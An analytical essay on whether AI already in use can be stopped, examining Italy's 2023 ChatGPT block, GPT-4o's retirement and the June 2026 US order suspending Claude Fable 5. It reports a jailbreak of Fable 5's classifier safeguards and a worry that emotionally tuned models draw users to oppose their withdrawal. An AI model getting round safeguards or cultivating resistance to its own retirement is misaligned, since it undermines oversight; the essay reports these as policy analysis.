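# Whether AI Already Built Into Products Can Be Stopped, and What That Means for Government Restraint

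## The argument that AI in use cannot be stopped

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise need human judgement or skill, such as translating a text, reading a medical scan or writing a program. Some people use it by opening a chatbot, but many others use it without having asked for it, because a company has built it into a search engine, a bank's fraud checks or the system that routes their phone calls. Governments differ on how much they should regulate AI. One argument for regulating it little is that it is now in so many products, and gives its users such an advantage, that nobody can stop it.

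The argument is about *deployment*, which means making an AI system available for real use, whether as a service, inside another product or as a downloadable file. An AI system is *embedded* when it is part of other products or work processes, so that removing it means changing them too. *Government restraint*, or a hands-off policy, means making few or no binding rules for AI.

### The argument in five steps

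People who make the argument tend to compress it into a sentence. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Companies have embedded AI in many products and work processes.
2. AI gives an advantage to those who use it.
3. So nobody will give it up, or nobody can.
4. So attempts to halt it fail.
5. So governments should hold back from regulating it.

The first four steps are claims of fact that evidence could support or undermine. Step 3 conflates a claim about what people want with one about what they are able to do. A firm that would never choose to drop an AI tool might do so within days under a court order. Step 4 is the easiest to refute, because a single successful stop disproves its general form. A defender could then claim only that most attempts fail, or that attempts to end AI altogether fail, but these weaker claims give less support to the conclusion.

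Step 5 is a claim about policy, and it does not follow from the other four without a further premise, such as that a rule is worth having only if it can stop AI, or that trying and failing does more damage than never trying. Neither premise is obvious. Plenty of regulation does not aim to stop a technology. Legislators could require brakes on cars without having the power to abolish cars, and a law can require tests before a product's release, reports of accidents, or compensation for people whom the product harms.

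The mechanism behind steps 1 to 3 is still plausible. Suppose an insurer starts using an AI system to draft replies to its customers. In the first week, the clerks could go back to writing their own letters the same afternoon. A year later, the insurer has hired fewer clerks, those who remain handle only the awkward cases, and its programmers have written billing software that reads the AI system's output. To switch the system off, the insurer would now have to recruit and retrain clerks and rewrite the billing software. *Deployment momentum* is this growing difficulty of withdrawing AI as users, firms and other systems come to depend on it. It comes in degrees, as does *reversibility*, which is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo a deployment. The insurer can still remove its system, but with more difficulty than in the first week.

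### What "stopping AI" can mean

A *stop* is any act that ends or suspends the operation of an AI system, a feature or a use. Stops vary enormously in size, and "stopping AI" can refer to at least five of them. (A *model*, in what follows, is the trained system that produces the output; a *provider* is the company that offers it.)

| What ends | What someone would have to do | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
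| All AI | Switch off every system in every country, including those inside banks, aircraft and phone networks | Only what never depended on AI |
| One model | Withdraw a particular trained system | The provider's other models, and all its rivals' |
| One provider | Bar a company from supplying any of its models, to everyone or to certain customers | Other companies' models |
| One feature | Disable an AI function inside a product, such as automatic summaries in an email program | The rest of the product |
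| One use | Forbid a purpose, such as scoring job applicants, whichever model does it | The same models, for other purposes |

The argument is persuasive largely because of the first row, ending all AI. It is hard to imagine anyone carrying out that stop, but few regulators have reason to order it. A court or ministry is far more likely to order one of the stops in the other rows, and the difficulty of ending all AI doesn't show whether those are feasible.

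How hard a model is to stop depends heavily on where it runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers. Products built on it send users' requests to the provider over the internet, so the provider can cut off one customer, or all of them, by refusing the requests. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, copy and run, because its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) are published. Its maker can take the file off its own website but cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. The two categories overlap somewhat, since a company can also host an open-weight model for its customers. The company can then shut down its own service, but not copies of the model running elsewhere.

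### What "cannot" can mean

The word "cannot" is about as loose as "stop". In its strictest sense, it means that no available action would work. By that standard, it is impossible, or nearly so, to erase a popular open-weight model from every computer that holds a copy, but a provider can stop a hosted model by no longer responding to requests.

More often, "cannot" means that a stop would do too much harm. Someone can turn the system off, but doing so would hurt people who have come to rely on it. Letters to the insurer might go unanswered, and the consequences at a hospital could be worse. This harm is real, but people can estimate it, reduce it by giving notice or arranging a replacement, and weigh it against whatever harm the AI system is doing. A claim that stopping would be too harmful leaves out most of the argument if it doesn't include that comparison.

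Sometimes the people who could order a stop do not want to. A legislature, for example, may have the authority but not the votes. This unwillingness can last for decades, but it reflects current opinion, which a serious accident or an election can change.

*Stopping power* is the legal authority to order a stop. It differs from the technical ability to carry one out, and often no single party has both. A regulator may have authority over a company but no access to its servers. The company can switch off its own model in minutes but may not be legally required to. A government may have neither authority over nor access to copies of an open-weight model on computers abroad. Someone who defends step 4 by citing downloaded files, banks' dependence on AI, and a reluctant parliament has given three different reasons, each of which applies to a different stop.

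### Trump's "We can't stop it"

"Can't" can also mean "must not", as it does in a remark by US President Donald Trump. On July 23, 2025, Trump presented his administration's AI plan to technology executives in Washington. He compared the AI industry to a newborn, "a beautiful baby", that the country had to let thrive, and said, "We can't stop it." He added that it couldn't be stopped with politics or "foolish rules". The wording is the same in Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), and in an NPR report published by Michigan Public, *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025).

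On its own, the sentence sounds like step 4, but in context it reads much more naturally as an instruction. People who say that they can't let a baby go hungry mean that the baby must be fed. The rest of the speech supports this reading. Less than a minute earlier in Roll Call's transcript, Trump had said that "individual smaller units" must not be allowed to stop AI, "because that's the only thing that can stop it". The smaller units are evidently the American states, whose AI laws Trump had just spent several minutes attacking. He had also warned the executives that a single hostile governor could "put you out of business". These remarks suggest that Trump believes governments can stop AI, or at least the companies that make it, and wants to prevent them from doing so.

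Trump also wanted some rules. In the next sentences of the speech he called for rules that are "smart", and his main demand was *preemption*, meaning a national law or order that overrides or blocks state laws. Michigan Public describes a plan that could withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considered burdensome. Trump's remark is therefore poor evidence that AI in use is unstoppable. It better illustrates how easily a speaker can move from a claim of fact to a policy, since a listener who takes "we can't" as a statement about what is possible may not notice that somebody has made a choice.

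### Older versions of the idea

The factual half of the argument has a scholarly precedent in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and little used, it is easy to change, but its effects have not yet appeared. By the time they have, in Collingridge's words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes this line in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) and explains the dilemma as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course.

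Collingridge's phrase "expensive, difficult and time consuming" fits the second sense of "cannot", the one about cost. He did not conclude that control was impossible, and much of his work was about how to make decisions that people can still correct once they learn more.

The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, argued that large technical systems gain "technological momentum" as they grow, which makes them harder to change. Money goes into equipment that has no other use, engineers train in skills that fit the system, and companies and public agencies come to have an interest in its survival. Society mostly shapes a system while it is young, but the system shapes society more as it ages. Hughes meant this as a middle position between the belief that technology drives history and the belief that society can make technology into whatever it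 likes. A system with momentum is hard to stop, but enough pressure can still stop it. Applied to AI, Hughes's account implies that some systems should be harder to stop than others. A bank's fraud detection, with decades of procedure built around it, has more momentum than a summary button that an email company added last spring.

Most scholars of technology are closer to Hughes than to those who think technological change is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* contrasts the academic view that societies shape their technologies with American public debate. In that debate, it argues, virtually every influential speaker, including computer scientists, presents AI as in some fundamental way out of control. This description is sweeping, but it fits both people who fear AI and people who sell it.

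### Kurzweil and Mechanize on inevitability

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an early statement of step 1 in 2005. He wrote that if all the world's AI systems suddenly stopped working, the economic infrastructure would come to a standstill. Banks would cease doing business, and most transport and communications would fail. He added that this had not been true ten years earlier. The website of his book *The Singularity Is Near* has a broader version, in which modern civilization would "grind to a halt" if all "intelligent software" stopped.

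Kurzweil was answering people who thought that AI had failed as a field in the 1980s, and the passage draws no conclusion about regulation. Its examples, none of them chatbots, include programs that route emails and phone calls, interpret electrocardiograms, help to land aircraft and watch stock trades for fraud. Kurzweil complained that people stop calling a technique AI once it works, and the thought experiment deliberately includes all such techniques. Under a definition that wide, step 1 was already true in 2005. But the wider the definition, the less the dependence has to do with any particular regulatory order, since suspending a chatbot leaves the phone network running. Kurzweil's scenario is the case in the first row of the table, happening all at once and without warning.

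A more recent and more ambitious argument comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilization in advance. It offers two kinds of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently and at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Second, societies with no contact develop in similar ways. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 met a people with irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. The essay concludes that AI able to replace human workers entirely will arrive regardless of who builds it, and that the only choice is whether to speed up its arrival. It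 also says that everyone should welcome this AI, and it ends with a recruitment notice.

Barnett and colleagues address cases in which governments seem to have stopped a technology. They argue that governments have restricted nuclear power only because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. In their view, the fair test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. US attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning is harder to explain, but they say it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of abstention is weak evidence that a useful technology can be stopped.

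Even if all of this is right, it concerns whether humanity will *develop* a kind of technology, not whether anyone can withdraw a system already in use. The essay concedes that delaying or regulating a technology's use "may be possible" and holds only that humanity cannot forgo the technology altogether. Its point about substitutes even implies that a single AI model should be among the easier things to restrict. On this view, a technology is easy to restrict when something else works about as well, and a model's users can usually turn to a competitor's. The encryption example does carry over, though mainly to open-weight models, which spread by copying in the same way.

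In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the essay's determinism. Kulveit grants that humanity does not coordinate well at present, but argues that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could learn to, and that a civilization which acted deliberately could choose its path among possible technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable". It is less secure as a forecast, because it relies on a trend towards better coordination that rivalry between companies and countries could easily reverse. In at least one modest precedent, biologists in the 1970s halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and later resumed them under safety rules.

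Collingridge's dilemma also supports the opposite conclusion to step 5. If AI becomes hard to withdraw once people depend on it, conditions are easiest to set before they do. On that view, deployment momentum is a reason for governments to act early.

### What to ask about each attempt

The record of actual attempts to stop AI is more informative than general claims that it can or cannot be stopped. Five questions help determine what a given attempt can prove.

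- What did the stop cover: all AI, a model, a provider, a feature or a use?
- Who ordered it and who carried it out? When these are different parties, the gap between stopping power and technical ability starts to matter.
- How long did it take, from the decision to the moment the system ceased to operate?
- What did it cost, and who paid? A provider's lost revenue is one kind of cost, and a user's lost work is another.
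- Did the stop last? If it ended, it matters whether the people who ordered it had got the changes they wanted, or whether they gave up, or users found a way round it.

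## How users reacted when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy and GPT-4o was retired

In two of the best-known attempts to stop an AI system, users were the main obstacle. In 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority took ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, offline in Italy, and some Italians looked for ways around the block. In 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users protested until the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI controlled access to both and could refuse requests at any time, so stopping them was technically easy. The two cases therefore test how far users can defeat or reverse such a stop.

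### The Italian order of March 2023

ChatGPT had been public for less than four months when it suffered a data breach on March 20, 2023. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Because a chatbot must process what people type to answer them, the order was in practice a ban on the service.

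The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision, restates the authority's reasons, which concerned OpenAI's use of personal data to train its algorithms, false information about people in ChatGPT's answers, and the lack of an age check on a service meant for users over 13.

The Garante had the power to stop ChatGPT in Italy but no access to the servers, so OpenAI carried out the stop itself, and quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "of course defer" to the Italian government. By April 1, people connecting from Italy could no longer use ChatGPT.

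OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5, days after ChatGPT was blocked, and asked it to lift the ban. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to that use and have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations, and to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a plan to verify users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

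ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline there and two days before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI had added an opt-out form, a fuller privacy policy and a "welcome back" page with links to the new notices. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe. According to iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy*, the company also began asking for a date of birth at sign-up and refusing children under 13, though this check is weak because a child can enter any date.

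The stop ended, then, because the regulator had obtained most of what it asked for. Users' resistance had little visible part in it.

### What the block did to programmers and share prices

The ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared changes in Italy with changes in similar countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences.

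In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that one measure of Italian programmers' output fell by half for two days after the ban, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, half the average of 2.4%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did any measure among users without an organisation. The effect was gone from the Wednesday on.

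A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not repeat the claim. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and other tasks that a project tracks. For two working days, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, though they concede that it may just have been a distraction. When they compared people working on the same project, they found some signs that experienced programmers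 produced less during the ban.

By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of software developers, reports that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

Depending on the measure and the sample, the block halved output, left it unchanged, raised it for beginners or cut it by about a twelfth. The effect on programmers was probably modest and uneven, so reasonable choices about what to count could determine whether it appeared positive or negative. Both papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky cover only public code and only a few days, so they cannot show what a block of several months would have done. They also measure the loss of one tool rather than of AI help in general, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

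Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared listed Italian firms with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than the comparison group, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which usually means that traders are less sure what a share is worth.

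An 8.7% gap can hardly reflect only the work lost when a four-month-old chatbot was unavailable for four weeks. Share prices depend on expectations, and investors may have feared a longer ban, or further rules in Italy that competitors abroad would escape. The gap is therefore evidence that investors placed a high value on access to AI or were very concerned about regulatory risk, but the study's design makes it hard to tell which. A firm's exposure to generative AI is also not the same as its staff's use of ChatGPT.

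### Evasion

The simplest way around the block was a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through a computer in another country, such as France, so that the user appears to be there. Another way was Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that hides where a connection comes from.

On April 3, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches for VPNs was 52 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Google scales the index separately for each country and period, so it shows a spike but not what share of Italian searches were for VPNs or how many people made them. Use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% higher that week, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.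 Searches for VPNs fell back to their earlier level once ChatGPT returned, according to *Beyond Code*.

None of these data record ChatGPT use. They cover all internet users in Italy, and people who searched for a VPN may not have installed one. But the timing makes it very likely that some people got around the block, and Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded in 2023 that such bans are "often ineffective".

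That conclusion goes too far. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, as the two economists themselves point out in the later paper, so evasion was probably most common on private devices. There is also direct evidence that the block reduced AI use among financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to examine analysts' work. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

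Evasion also depended on ChatGPT still running outside Italy. OpenAI blocked connections from Italy, but users could use a VPN to connect through another country. If a provider switches off a hosted model in every country, a VPN can't restore access. The Italian case is therefore better evidence of the limits of one country acting alone than of whether anyone can stop a hosted model.

### DeepSeek and the annulled fine

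On January 30, 2025, the Garante used the same kind of emergency order to bar the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide, from processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, a very different answer from Altman's. The authority relies on the provider to carry out such an order, so the provider needs some reason to cooperate. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and the order could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

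The Garante continued to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined the company 15 million euros, partly for failing to carry out the information campaign ordered in 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the judge held that the Irish authority had jurisdiction over the case from then on, even though the alleged breaches were older.

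*Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary by legal scholars, argues that this reasoning leaves a gap, because Italy can no longer punish conduct from before the subsidiary existed and it is doubtful that Ireland can. A dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, and on the court's logic the company could defeat all their pending fines by opening an office in the EU. According to the subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the record is one fine, which did not survive.

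The ruling does less to weaken the power to stop a service. It annulled the fine but not the 2023 order, so in this case suspending the service proved easier than enforcing a penalty. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures in urgent cases. These measures can last up to three months, longer than the whole ChatGPT block.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

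OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without being ordered to. On August 7, 2025, it replaced the model with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT's menu. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

Users reacted fiercely when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and much of the reaction was about loss. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the model as "like a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

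Users protested GPT-4o's retirement for practical reasons as well as out of grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others came from people who had built their work around it, one of whom called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. About 6% of posts combined attachment with practical dependence. Some of the posts that did not express attachment show deployment momentum on a small scale, because people had tuned their prompts and habits to one model and did not want to start again. These shares describe the movement and not ChatGPT's customers in general, since people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

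OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account when it announced the final retirement on January 29, 2026. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also said it had since made its newer models friendlier and more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, just over six months after the first attempt. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. At the time of the announcement, software developers could still connect to the model directly.

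Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If OpenAI calculated the 0.1% from a base of that size, it would be about 800,000 people, or fewer if the base was daily users. The figure understates how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who also had to select it. But it does show that few people still relied on the model by then, which matters most for judging how much harm a stop would do.

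### Whether users made either stop infeasible

When users evade a stop, it stays in force but no longer reaches everyone. Users who are attached to a product also have a reason to press whoever can order the stop to reverse the decision. In August 2025 that pressure led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI was always able to withdraw the model entirely, but for six months it was unwilling to.

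One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), regards such attachment as a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The worry is reasonable, since a provider that found a dangerous flaw in a popular model might face the same protests, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a motive to give in. But GPT-4o is weak evidence of how a provider would act in that case. OpenAI withdrew it to simplify its products, not for any urgent reason, so it lost little by giving in.

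Some users got around the block in Italy, and users delayed the retirement of GPT-4o, but they made neither stop infeasible. OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o worked after the company had offered a closer substitute and waited for most people to stop using the model. OpenAI has since given longer notice. Its *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 allow 90 days before the retirement of one older model, o3, and 30 days for another, GPT-4.5.

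The Italian case is more dated because ChatGPT was then a novelty with little built on it. Even in November 2023, it had only about 100 million weekly users worldwide. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A four-week national block would now interrupt far more work, and more people would have a reason to evade it. The retirement of GPT-4o happened at roughly the present scale, but its users could switch to another model in the same window. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 is a harder test, because neither of these cases shows what happens when a widely used model disappears suddenly on government orders.

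## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers that evening. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

### From release to withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 the company released a newer model of the same class in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the request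 went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised this on a White House call about something else. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

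On June 12 the administration first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade the company. The two sides disagree about the tone of the conversations and how hard it was to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The models stayed online through the afternoon.

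At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before giving anyone abroad or any foreign national access to either model, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

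Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. The company had refused a request from some of the most senior officials in the country, but it obeyed this order because it was legally binding, while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

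Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people open an account with an email address, without stating their nationality. A VPN can disguise a user's location, and even a true location does not show nationality. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build identity checks.

The broad stop was easier than a narrow one would have been, because Anthropic could switch the models off for the whole world in an evening but had no way to switch them off for foreigners alone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If providers adopt such controls, a government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing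 its own citizens, which would make such an order politically easier to give.

Because the withdrawal was worldwide, users also could not get around it by connecting through another country with a VPN, as some Italians had done in 2023.

### What happened to customers' work

The effect on customers depended on how they accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. Requests for Fable 5 through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model, returned errors. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and told customers that all other Claude models still worked.

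*Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, a notice from LLM Gateway, shows how such a suspension works for a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The notice is undated and attributes the suspension to "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, so it may concern a different dispute, but the mechanics would be much the same. Requests that named Fable 5 returned an error code meaning that the model was gone. When customers let the gateway choose a model, it skipped Fable 5. Customers whose software always asked for Fable 5 had to change the name to another model, such as Opus 4.8, but could leave the rest of the request unchanged.

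Switching a simple program to another model means changing one line. Long automated jobs were harder to recover, since someone had to find out how far the work had got and whether another model could finish it. Developers found such jobs frozen partway through, and companies hurried to swap in rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for the loss. Subscribers who had been promised Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22 had it for little more than three days before the withdrawal.

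People who switched to Opus 4.8 got a model that cost half as much to use but was weaker at programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. That is a substantial difference for a firm with difficult programming work. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken engineers more than two months by hand. The difference probably mattered very little for drafting emails.

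These reports show disruption but do not estimate how much work was lost. The loss would also be harder to estimate than in the Italian case, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 left no unaffected country to compare with.

The order also hurt Anthropic. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that investors might now doubt whether the company could stay at the leading edge if the government kept singling out its models.

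### The staged return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Talks at the Commerce Department had stalled by June 16 but later resumed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

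Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps switch automatically, but API customers have to set this up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

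As in Italy, the stop ended after the provider made changes the authorities wanted. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez stresses that the return was gradual and conditional on evidence. He writes that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of return. The government also had its own reasons to settle, since a long ban on a leading American model could have damaged confidence in the whole US industry.

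### The dispute over the evidence

Officials said they imposed the export controls because Anthropic would not act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that deeper engagement by the company could have avoided the controls.

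Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws. It later tested other models on the one demonstration in Amazon's report that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every model it tried could reproduce the result, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

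By June 15, more than 100 cybersecurity experts had called for the government to reverse the order, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris argued that the report showed the model doing work that defenders need AI to do.

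Anthropic and the government disagreed partly about what the evidence had to show. If much weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, and Anthropic has a strong case that they could. Its tests come from an interested party, but it named the models, whereas the government did not publish its evidence. Officials could still reply that the technique mattered as a warning, because Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had got past them within days. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose this threat because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic's comparison does not address this worry, and the company expected that someone would eventually find a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It relied on making one hard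 to find and on monitoring use closely enough to catch it.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Others suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". If officials had several motives, it is hard to judge the decision on the jailbreak alone.

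### Legal authority and due process

The order rested on a law that was not written for AI. Three days later, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that its most likely basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which control the export of sensitive goods and technology. They let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

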